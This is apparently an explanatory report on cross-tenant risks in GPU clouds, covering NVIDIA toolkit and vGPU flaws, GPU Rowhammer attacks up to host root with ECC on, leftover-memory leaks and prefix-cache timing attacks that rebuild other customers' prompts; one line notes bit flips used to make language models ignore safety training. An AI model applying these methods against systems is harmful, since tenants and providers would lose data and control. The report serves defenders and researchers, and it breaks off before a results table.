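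The same bulletin covers CVE-2025-23267, which two researchers at Huawei Cloud found in another of the toolkit's hooks. A crafted image could make that hook follow a link to a location it should not access. NVIDIA lists data tampering and denial of service as possible effects, while *CVE-2025-23267* (liyajie, 2025), a message to a public security mailing list, describes a possible container escape. Neither account includes a demonstration.

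The table gives the versions of the Container Toolkit that each flaw affects and whether anyone has shown an escape.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Fixed in | Escape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1, except with CDI | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | Demonstrated | Wiz, CERT-EU |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Versions with the incomplete fix, before 1.17.4 | Not given by Wiz | 1.17.4 | Not shown separately | Wiz |
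| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7; with CDI, only those before 1.17.5 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | Demonstrated | CERT-Renater, Wiz |
| CVE-2025-23267 | Same as CVE-2025-23266 | 8.5 | 1.17.8 | Described as possible | CERT-Renater, liyajie |

Administrators who installed the toolkit through the GPU Operator needed Operator version 24.6.2 for the first fix and 25.3.1 for the 2025 hook flaws. NVIDIA's bulletin lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version, although Wiz includes it among the vulnerable ones.

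In each case the attacker has to get a malicious image onto the host. On a service that runs customers' own containers, a tenant can upload one. Elsewhere the attacker might publish an image and persuade a developer to try it, or break into the repository where a company keeps its images. A host with no connection to the public internet can still load a malicious image, so Wiz advises operators to prioritise patching by whose images a machine runs rather than by whether outsiders can reach it over the network.

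### What "35% of cloud environments" counts

Wiz wrote in the title of its first post on CVE-2024-0132 that the flaw affected "over 35% of cloud environments", but the post does not define an environment or explain how Wiz arrived at the number. Wiz sells software that scans its customers' cloud accounts, so the figure probably means that over a third of the organisations it scanned had at least one machine with a vulnerable version of the toolkit. If so, a retailer with one vulnerable test machine counts as much as a cloud provider with thousands of GPU hosts.

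The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many machines an attacker could have taken over. Many machine images come with the toolkit installed, so some of the machines may never have started a GPU container. Others ran only images that their owners had built, which leaves an attacker no easy way in. The percentage also combines hosts that have one owner with hosts that several customers share, although an escape is far more serious on a shared host. Companies that pay for a cloud security scanner may not be typical either.

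Wiz found that the flaw worked on several cloud providers' systems, which is better evidence of the danger to tenants. In some cases, an attacker could use it to compromise a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. Wiz says CVE-2025-23266 potentially puts thousands of organisations at risk, but again doesn't explain the count.

### What changes with a virtual machine

If each tenant has their own virtual machine, the Container Toolkit runs inside it, so a tenant who exploits the toolkit takes over only an operating system they already control. The same is true of the ordinary GPU driver when the tenant runs a separate copy in the virtual machine. An intruder who broke in through a serving engine can still use such an exploit to move from the engine's container to everything else the victim runs in that virtual machine.

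To reach another tenant, the attacker has to get through the hypervisor. It offers its guests (the operating systems inside the virtual machines) far fewer functions than a kernel offers its containers, so there is usually less code to attack. But hypervisors also have flaws, even on hosts without GPUs. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes an October flaw that let a guest read the host's memory on a commercial service. Researchers also ran code on the host, but only in laboratory tests. A month later, researchers read 127 gigabytes of a cloud host's memory from inside a guest through a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that this flaw affected hosts that had AMD processors and let customers run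 virtual machines inside their virtual machines.

How much NVIDIA software stays exposed depends on how the provider assigns the GPU. If a virtual machine gets a whole GPU, the guest's driver controls the chip directly and the tenant doesn't need an NVIDIA driver on the host. If it gets a virtual GPU, the host must run NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager, which divides the chip among the guests and carries out operations that no guest may perform alone. The manager has to read messages from the guests, and a malicious tenant, who controls the driver in their own guest, can send it malformed ones. This makes the manager a shared target, much as the host's driver is for containers.

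### Flaws in the virtual GPU manager

CVE-2025-23284, which NVIDIA published in August 2025, is one such flaw. A malicious guest could make the manager write more data into a temporary area of memory than it could hold, the same kind of error as those in llama.cpp. NVIDIA writes in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, that a successful attack "might lead to code execution", a crash, a leak or altered data. The entry lists the R570 series of drivers as affected.

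NVIDIA scored the flaw at 7.8, which may understate its importance to a cloud provider. The score depends partly on whether an attack can do harm beyond the component that contains the flaw, and NVIDIA judged that it could not. An escape from a guest to the host would normally count as such harm, and changing that one judgement raises the score to 8.8.

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated an escape through this flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in August 2025. In October 2026, a statistical model that predicts attacks estimated about a 0.2% chance of exploitation in the following month. Such models learn mostly from detected attacks, so they may underestimate the risk here, because only GPU cloud tenants could exploit this flaw and their attacks could go undetected.

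The May 2026 flaw CVE-2026-24201 is milder. The manager could read or write outside its intended memory area, and NVIDIA lists altered data, a crash or a leak as possible effects, but not code execution. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24201* records a severity of 5.8 and rates the attack as difficult. The flaw affects several series of the manager, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) lists all versions up to vGPU 20.0 among those affected. NVIDIA does not describe the flaw as an escape, but a leak from the manager could still matter to tenants because the manager handles the work of every guest on the GPU.

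NVIDIA disclosed a more dangerous flaw in the manager at the same time. The company describes it in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* as a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which an attacker may have since filled with other data. NVIDIA lists code execution and higher privileges among the possible effects. As of 25 May, the security company Tenable knew of no working attack on that month's manager flaws (*NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager の複数の脆弱性 (2026 年 5 月)*, 2026).

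### The same driver flaws on both sides

The worst flaw that NVIDIA fixed that month, CVE-2026-24187, was another use-after-free, with a severity score of 8.8. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the ordinary Linux driver, the guest driver and the virtual GPU manager as affected, which suggests that the three share code. An attacker who exploits such a flaw in the guest driver gains more control over their own virtual machine, but exploiting it in the manager or in a driver that containers share could give them control of the host. NVIDIA said that code execution was possible but did not report a demonstrated escape.

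NVIDIA released fixes for flaws in its drivers, Triton and TensorRT-LLM at about the same time. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to the sites of a research-computing consortium, identified the Linux driver as the most relevant to those sites. Shared research clusters let many researchers run their own programs, so administrators must consider attackers who already have an account.

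NVIDIA's next large set of fixes, published on 30 September 2026, covered 114 flaws. The May bulletin had covered 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of the September flaws were in the display driver, with 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. The display driver also runs NVIDIA's data-centre cards. The flaws include memory errors, missing access checks and confusion between types of data, in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel and in firmware, the built-in software that operates the hardware.

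ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) lists five of the high-severity driver flaws: CVE-2026-47496, CVE-2026-47501, CVE-2026-47503, CVE-2026-47591 and CVE-2026-47597. Most of them could allow an attacker to run code and gain higher privileges. No one has publicly demonstrated an escape using any of the five, but attackers did use undisclosed NVIDIA driver flaws to break into the South Korean provider NHN Cloud.

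The other 16 flaws were in the virtual GPU software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) identifies the most serious as CVE-2026-47574, in the Linux version of the virtual GPU manager, with a severity of 9.9. In the version of the scoring system that NVIDIA used in its 2025 bulletins, a flaw can score above 9.8 only if the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. NVIDIA therefore probably judged that this flaw could affect more than the manager, which is the main danger for a provider with several tenants on one GPU. The score reflects what the flaw makes possible and is not evidence that anyone has used it to escape.

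The increase from 14 to 114 flaws may be partly due to searches by AI models, though the totals do not indicate how the flaws were found. The increase alone does not show that the driver got worse. Many of the flaws may also be useless to a tenant, because the bulletin covers Windows desktops as well as Linux servers.

Tenants cannot install most of these fixes themselves. Containers use the driver on the provider's host, and the provider generally has to stop every GPU workload on that host to replace the driver. A tenant with a virtual GPU can update the guest's driver, but only the provider can update the manager, which protects tenants from each other.

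## Can a GPU program corrupt memory it is not allowed to write?

A GPU program can change data outside its own memory through Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips. The program never writes to the data it changes, so page tables do not stop it. Because the weakness is in the hardware, a provider cannot remove it with a software update, unlike flaws in NVIDIA's container tools and drivers. The attacker has to run their own programs on the GPU, so customers who can only send prompts to a model cannot carry out the attack.

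### How repeated access flips a bit

GPU memory stores each bit as charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks, so the chip regularly refreshes each row by reading it and writing it back. GDDR6 memory refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

Opening a row causes slight electrical interference in the rows beside it, which makes their cells leak charge faster. This is harmless in ordinary use, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in an adjacent row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

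Bits in newer memory chips tend to flip after fewer row openings because the cells are smaller and closer together. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 139,000 openings to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. The GPUs they tested took around 11,000.

GDDR6 chips have a built-in defence called target row refresh. It detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

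The weak cells are in different places on each card, so an attacker starts by hammering rows in their own memory and checking which bits change. This search has often taken hours, while exploiting a weak cell afterwards takes seconds or minutes.

### Why a flip in a page table is worse than one in a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which some bits set the digits and others set the scale. In one common format, flipping the highest scale bit turns a weight of 0.1 into about 6,554, which can ruin the calculations that depend on it. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes the same weight by less than 0.1%. An attacker can damage the model this way but learns nothing about it.

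An entry in a page table contains the number of a block of physical memory. Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to block 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the highest bit flips, the entry becomes 1101 and points to block 13. The GPU has no record of the original entry, so it lets the attacker use block 13 as if the driver had assigned it to them.

If block 13 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write entries there that point to any block on the card. They can then read and change every user's data in GPU memory without flipping another bit. Each entry also has a field that shows whether an address is in the GPU's memory or the host's. By changing that field, the attacker can reach the host's memory too, unless an IOMMU restricts the GPU's access.

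NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables far from users' data, so hammering rows in the attacker's own memory would not affect them. Attacks on page tables therefore begin by getting the driver to place a page table over a weak cell the attacker has already found. The flip must also hit a useful bit of the page-table entry. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 9.2% of flips met all the conditions.

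### From damaged models to control of the host

In July 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto published *GPUHammer*, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 that some clouds rent out. In a summary quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, they report eight bit flips in four banks. A bank is a section of memory with its own set of rows, and an A6000 has 384 banks.

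The team used these flips to alter the weights of models on the same card. Accuracy was 80% before the attack, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers warned that such attacks could cause "catastrophic brain damage" to a model (University of Toronto, *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*). Other researchers have used bit flips to make language models ignore their safety training (Lin and colleagues, *GPUBreach*).

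Eight bit flips on one card didn't show whether other cards were vulnerable or whether an attacker could do more than damage data. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and got flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s, but on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada. Flip rates on the A6000s ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte and averaged 1,032, so a result from one card is a poor guide to another, even of the same model.

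Hu and colleagues then used a bit flip in a page table to read and overwrite a secret that another program held in the host's memory. This took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the search for a suitable flip. They found an average of 4.65 new flips an hour per A6000, so if 9.2% are usable, an attacker would find a usable one roughly every two hours.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues targeted the page directory, one level higher, which tells the GPU where to find page tables. A flip there can make the GPU use a fake page table that the attacker has written. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a desktop card, and 202 on an A6000. Like the attack by Hu and colleagues, GeForge reached the host's memory only with the IOMMU off.

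GPUBreach, announced in April 2026, removed that condition. Lin and colleagues took over the GPU's page tables, then altered data that the driver trusted, in message areas that an IOMMU leaves open to the GPU. This made the driver write outside its intended memory in the host's kernel, which gave the attackers a root shell. The step from GPU to host relies on a weakness in the driver as well as on Rowhammer, so better checks in the driver could block it.

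They also stole secret keys from a program using cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The victim's program and the attacker's took turns on the same GPU, as they would under ordinary time-slicing. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which paid a $600 reward.

### GPUThor and the number of flips

All four attacks fail when ECC is on, because they produce too few flips to overwhelm it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a stronger attack can succeed with ECC on. Much of the work in earlier attacks went into evading target row refresh. GPUThor evades it more efficiently, so it can open the rows beside the target 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

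Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on each of four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which preceded Ada. With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary computer memory, has produced up to 550,000 on DDR4, so GPU memory no longer looks much more resistant than DDR4.

The paper's largest figure, 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, is misleading because it compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When the team ran both attacks on the same card, GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000.

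An attacker who can cause more bit flips also finds a usable one sooner. Finding a usable flip and taking over the page tables on the A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. A provider relying on spotting suspicious activity would have almost no time to react to the faster attack.

The table lists the earlier attacks' results on the A6000 first, then GPUThor's results with ECC off and on. The flip counts come from Lin and colleagues' comparison. GPUThor's times include the search.

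| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | ECC | IOMMU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Damaged model weights |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Off | Off | Control of GPU and host memory |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Off | Off | Control of GPU and host memory |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Stolen keys and weights; root shell on the host |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory in 1.2 minutes |
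| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory in 1.2 minutes |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory in 0.6 minutes |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory in 1.1 minutes |
| GPUThor | A6000 | Not reported | On | Off | Root rights on the host, using double flips |
| GPUThor | A6000 | Not reported | On | On | Root rights on the host, using a triple flip |

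### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

ECC protects data in small pieces called words, each with its own check bits. NVIDIA does not publish its method, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that the A6000 protects each 16-byte (128-bit) word with 8 check bits. The memory controller calculates the check bits when it writes a word and again when it reads it. If the two sets differ, at least one bit has flipped.

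In a textbook error-correcting code, each bit has a number, which lets the controller locate a flipped bit. The controller uses the check bits to determine whether an odd or even number of bits flipped and to calculate a combination of the flipped bits' numbers. In binary, this combination has a 1 in each column where an odd number of those numbers have a 1.

If only bit 9 flips, the controller gets an odd count and the combination 9. It flips bit 9 back, and the program continues with correct data.

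If bits 3 and 5 flip, their numbers are 0011 and 0101, which combine to 0110, or 6. The count is even, so more than one bit must be wrong. The controller can detect this error but can't correct it, because flips in bits 2 and 4 would also give 6.

If bits 3, 5 and 9 flip, the combination is 1111, or 15, and the count is odd. A single flip in bit 15 would give the same result, so the controller flips bit 15, which was correct, and records a successful correction. The program goes on using the word, which now has four wrong bits.

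The A6000 behaved the same way. It stopped its programs after double bit flips, but after a triple flip it altered a fourth bit and counted the result as a corrected error.

Codes of the type NVIDIA uses are supposed to correct every single flip and detect every double flip. By a standard result in coding theory, 8 check bits can do this only for words of at most 128 bits, including the check bits. The inferred layout has 136 bits, so either the real layout is different or the controller treats some double flips as single ones, which would make silent errors easier to cause.

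### Taking over a card with ECC on

Across the four cards with ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 cases of two bit flips in the same 16-byte word and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These counts indicate the errors ECC would have to handle, but don't show how it would handle them.

The GPUThor team turned ECC on and hammered four banks of an A6000, which produced 94 double flips and one triple flip. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports takeovers with ECC on for all four card models, but the GPUThor paper tested this only on the A6000. The team rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

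The triple flip was in a part of a page-table entry that was useful to an attacker. The GPU treated it as a repaired error, so nothing crashed, and the team could gain root privileges on the host the same way GPUBreach did, even with the IOMMU on.

Double flips are harder to use because the GPU kills every running program when it detects one. But the damaged data stays usable for about 10 milliseconds first. The team had prepared everything else in advance, so with the IOMMU off, they needed less than a millisecond to give their own program root rights on the host, and it kept those rights after the GPU stopped. GPUBreach's way around the IOMMU is hard to complete before the GPU stops. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in a suitable place.

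Finding suitable flips without repeatedly crashing the card took four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes. The team assumed an attacker with sole use of the GPU, which makes the placement of data in memory easier to predict. Their result shows that a tenant can take over the host with ECC on, but not how easily a tenant could do so while sharing the card. One triple flip is also too few to estimate how many an attacker would find on a typical A6000.

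### How much time an attacker can take from a GPU

Crashing a GPU is much easier than taking it over, because any double bit flip is enough. On these workstation cards, one uncorrectable error kills every program on the GPU, including other tenants', and the card must be reset before anyone can use it again. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour on the A6000, and they estimate one every 20 minutes on the A5000. The cloud study they cite found that recovery can take up to 20 minutes.

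The share of time the GPU is available is the time between recovery and the next crash, divided by that time plus the recovery time. This is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%, for the A6000 and 20 / (20 + 20), or 50%, for the A5000. For the A6000, the team used an average recovery time of 0.3 hours (18 minutes) and calculated that the GPU would be unavailable 22.7% of the time, or about 5.5 hours a day.

These figures assume that the attacker gets back onto the card as soon as it recovers. A provider that links the crashes to one customer could prevent that. But the victim may lose more than the downtime, because a training job also loses any progress since it last saved its state.

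When an uncorrectable error occurs, the GPU replaces the affected row with one of the bank's eight spares after the next reset. The researchers disabled this replacement on their own card for most of their tests, which an ordinary tenant could not do. A tenant would have to keep moving to new rows, but the 384 banks contain plenty of them.

After a ninth error in one bank, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty. The team's A6000 reached this state within 18 hours. An owner could wear out a card this way to get a new one for free.

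### NVIDIA's advice and the researchers' reply

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level ECC, which the GPU's memory controller performs. On-die ECC works inside the memory chip, and cards from the newer Hopper and Blackwell generations that support it use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

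The advice was sound at the time, and turning on ECC still stops the weaker attacks. But ECC slows programs, its check bits would take up about 3 gigabytes on an A6000, and Hu and colleagues cite a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth. A provider that rents out GPUs by the hour therefore has less memory and speed to sell with ECC on, which helps explain why some leave it off.

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out, and OSG (2026) summarised it for its research-computing sites. NVIDIA recommends using ECC together with an IOMMU that is verifiably restricting the GPU, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It also advises operators to monitor memory-error counts and review how tenants share GPUs. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update doesn't fully solve the problem.

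According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is true for double flips but too optimistic for triple flips, since the team got root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Both are still worth having because they raise the number of flips an attacker needs. With ECC off, one well-placed flip is enough. With ECC on and the IOMMU off, the attacker needs two flips in the same word, and with both on they appear to need three, which are much rarer. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, often leaves the IOMMU off by default, so operators need to check it.

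The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust one another. Giving each tenant a separate GPU protects their GPU data from other tenants, but it doesn't protect the host from a tenant with their own card, so other tenants on that host could still be at risk.

The researchers say that a complete fix needs new hardware. A stronger error-correcting code could repair several flips in a word, but it would use even more memory and reduce speed further. The memory could also count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The industry has already standardised a related method for GDDR6, called refresh management, which gives the memory extra time for refreshes when a program opens rows very often.

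As a measure that could come sooner, Hu and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables physically separate from users' data at all times or place them unpredictably. This should make a takeover much harder, but an attacker could still crash the card or damage another tenant's model.

The GPUThor team said it would withhold its attack code until 15 November 2026. Part of the attack is based on GPUBreach's code, which was already public.

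### Which GPUs are known to be vulnerable

Published attacks have flipped bits on the RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. These are Ampere-generation desktop and workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas large language models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM.

GDDR6 alone does not make a card vulnerable to the known attacks. Lin and colleagues got no bit flips on the A10, a data-centre card of the same generation with GDDR6, or on the newer L4 and L40 data-centre cards and several Ada workstation cards. OSG nevertheless mentions the A10 as a model that its sites should consider. Lin and colleagues tested only 1 gigabyte of memory on each card, so they could have missed weak cells elsewhere. The memory's manufacturer may also matter. All of Hu and colleagues' cards had Samsung memory, as did the A6000 in the GPUThor tests.

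There is less evidence about HBM. The GPUThor team tested one HBM card, the A30, and found no bit flips. The A30 uses the same chip design as the A100, a data-centre GPU that companies have used to train many large models. The Next Web reports that, according to NVIDIA, the same attack caused no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of this memory. Lin and colleagues wrote in *GPUBreach* that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3.

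HBM is not immune to Rowhammer, however, as Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Olgun and others that found flips in HBM2 chips. To cause such flips, a GPU program would also have to get past the card's defences, and the known methods have not done so. NVIDIA's 2025 notice listed Hopper and Blackwell, as well as Ampere, among the generations that might be affected.

If someone caused bit flips on an A100, its additional protections would help against crashes, because the card can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. They would help less against a takeover. GPUThor notes that the A100's ECC has the same weakness to triple flips, but does not produce such flips on that card.

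HBM3 and the newer graphics memory GDDR7 correct errors inside the memory chip. This should make an attack harder but may not prevent it. Researchers have made Rowhammer work against DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, which has the same kind of protection.

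## Can one customer's prompts and answers reach another through memory or caches?

Machines keep prompts and answers in memory after using them, so customers' data can also leak without a bit flip or a break-in. A GPU may leave one program's data in memory, where the next program can read it, or a serving engine may mistakenly use one customer's stored data to answer another. Even an engine that works correctly may reply faster to text that someone else has already sent, so a customer can learn something about another person's prompt by timing the replies.

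### Memory that the GPU did not clear

Each processing unit in a GPU has a small, fast memory, often called local memory, into which a program copies the numbers it is about to use. Some GPUs did not erase those numbers when the program ended, so the next program on that unit could read them, even if it belonged to a different user.

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals*, a report describing this flaw (CVE-2023-4969) in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google also found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and Trail of Bits saw no leak on the Intel GPUs it tested. Researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs years earlier. In the academic version of the report, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) suspect that this earlier work is part of the reason they found none on NVIDIA GPUs.

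The team demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card with 84 processing units. The attacker's program could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran one of the victim's programs. The victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model with about 33 layers in llama.cpp, so a single query leaked about 181 megabytes (33 × 5.5).

The leaked data consisted of numbers, which the team had to turn into text. They first collected about 80 megabytes of the model's weights, enough to recognise which public model the victim was using. An attacker could then download a complete copy. The team next looked for the input to the model's last layer, a list of numbers computed from the conversation so far. The layer multiplies this list by a large table of weights to choose the next word. The table is about 128 megabytes, too large to steal this way, but the downloaded copy contains it.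 The list is only about 4 kilobytes, so it fits in local memory and leaks in full. The team could follow the victim's answer as the model wrote it by repeating the multiplication for each word.

The stolen text was readable but had errors. Some words were missing because the attacker's program had not run at the right moment, and others were replaced by related words, such as one company's name in place of another's.

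The team also made the attack easier by replacing one of llama.cpp's routines with a version that kept the whole list in local memory, which they describe as normal practice for GPU programs. An attacker would need to run programs on the victim's GPU while the victim was using a public model on it. Running the attacker's and victim's programs in separate containers did not prevent the leak. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably not exposed, because they seldom let customers share a GPU in this way, but could not confirm it.

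A GPU can prevent the leak by clearing local memory as part of finishing each program. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared it with a separate program, but an attacker's program could run first.

Imagination released a fix in December 2023, and Qualcomm patched some devices. Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, though a laptop with the older M2 was still vulnerable in January 2024. AMD began releasing driver updates in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow machines on which several processes would otherwise share the GPU. Updating the driver without turning on the mode may therefore leave a machine exposed.

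AMD has since dealt with two related leaks. The first, described in AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, involves image data left in registers, the GPU's smallest and fastest storage. AMD offers the same optional mode as a remedy. The second, CVE-2024-36353, left data in the card's main memory. *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* rates its severity at 6.5 and lists version 6.10 of the Linux kernel as the fix. This second flaw did not affect the Instinct data-centre GPUs that run large models.

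### Engines that mix up customers' requests

Clearing memory between processes does not protect customers who share one serving engine, since only the engine's own records keep their data apart.

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi and colleagues attribute the leak to a bug in a caching system. Since users saw stored conversations, the fault was probably in the software that keeps chat histories rather than in GPU memory. There appears to be no public report of a commercial service mixing up customers' KV caches.

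Researchers have found flaws in serving engines that could cause such a mix-up, including some that the GRIEF fuzzer found in vLLM and SGLang. The way engines label stored data could also cause one. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that an engine divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and computes a short label for each block from its tokens and the previous block's label. If a new prompt produces the same labels, the engine reuses the stored results. Two different texts can occasionally produce the same label, and *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that a request can then read blocks that belong to another prompt. Longer labels computed with a cryptographic function make this practically impossible.

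A bit flip in a shared block also affects every request that uses the block, according to the same paper, which studies flips like those that Rowhammer causes. Most such flips change the answers without making them obviously broken, so customers may not notice.

### How GIFT keeps track of each customer's data

Shi and colleagues built GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking) to keep customers' data apart even if an attacker controls the serving engine. This works because the engine can schedule requests without reading them.

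The customer's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with the customer's own key. The engine receives only the encrypted tokens. A small separate program, the monitor, holds the keys and is the only software that can operate the GPUs. It decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records which customer owns each region of GPU memory.

The engine must send the monitor a request each time it needs to run a GPU program. The monitor has a rule for each permitted program that specifies which inputs affect which outputs. If all the private inputs belong to one customer, the monitor records that customer as the owner of the output and starts the program. If they belong to different customers, it rejects the request. Model weights have a special owner, so programs can combine them with anyone's data. The monitor encrypts each answer with its owner's key before releasing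 it, so a customer who receives someone else's answer can't read it.

GIFT would block the attack that gave Bob a reply addressed to Alice, because the GPU program's inputs would have two owners. It also blocks reads of any memory without a recorded owner, which protects data left over from earlier requests.

GIFT records owners for whole blocks of memory, because one customer's data usually sits together and tracking every byte would be too slow. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier system that added tracking instructions to GPU programs and made applications 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. To limit delays, GIFT also has the CPU check upcoming programs while the GPU is still running earlier ones.

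On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced requests processed per second by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, a research engine. It used at most 1.24 extra CPU cores and 130 megabytes of memory. A version called GIFT-CC also uses hardware encryption to protect data from the host's administrator. It reduced the request rate by up to 6.7% in most tests and 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them.

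These tests measured speed. The case for GIFT's security comes from its design, mainly that customers have to trust 5,600 lines of monitor code instead of the 3.6 million lines in vLLM and the libraries it uses. The team wrote the rules partly by hand for 29 families of GPU programs and used an automated tool to check that each program moved data only as its rule described. An operator who can't get a program's source code would have to guess its rule from test runs.

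GIFT might add more overhead in a commercial service than it did in these tests. It adds random padding to each token before encryption so that repeated words don't look alike. This means the engine can't recognise when two customers' prompts begin with the same text, and it may not recognise this for one customer's prompts either. Many services save a lot of money by reusing stored prompts, but the paper does not list this reuse among the features turned on for the tests.

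### What a fast reply reveals

Many prompts begin with the same text. An app may put the same instructions before each question, and a chat service resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the engine has already processed that opening text, or prefix, it can reuse the KV cache and process only the new part. This is called prefix caching, and it shortens the wait for the first word of the answer.

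In a cache that all customers share, the labels depend only on the text, not on who sent it. An attacker with only an ordinary account can therefore send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the reply. If the reply comes unusually quickly, someone has probably sent a prompt with the same opening recently.

An attacker can guess another customer's prompt one piece at a time because the cache reuses partial matches. They try candidates for the first piece until one matches, keep it, and move on to the second. If the prompt has ten pieces and each could be any of 50 candidates, this takes at most 500 guesses. Guessing the whole prompt at once could take up to 50 to the tenth power guesses, or about 98 quadrillion.

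Guessing one piece at a time works only if the attacker can detect when one more piece matches. If the engine shares text only in units of two pieces, the attacker has to guess both together. Each of the five units then has 2,500 candidates, for a total of 12,500 guesses. With units of five pieces, the total is 625 million. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposes this kind of limit for SGLang, with little expected effect on speed.

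### Rebuilding prompts on a test server

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their speed. When requests are waiting, SGLang's scheduler first serves those that share the most text with the cache. The team used a language model on the attacker's own computer to suggest likely next tokens in another customer's prompt, then sent these guesses among filler requests that kept the server busy. The reply to a correct guess came back before the replies to wrong ones.

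The attacker in this study has an ordinary account, knows how the server schedules requests and how the model splits text into tokens, and can send unlimited requests. The team ran Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on one A100 and tested three collections of prompts and three levels of attacker knowledge. In the easiest case for stealing personal details, the attacker knows an app's prompt template and has to find only what the user typed into it. In another, the attacker knows the user's text and the model's answer, and wants the template, which may be a company's trade secret.

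The table shows how many prompts (or the unknown parts of them) the team recovered completely, with the average number of guesses in brackets.

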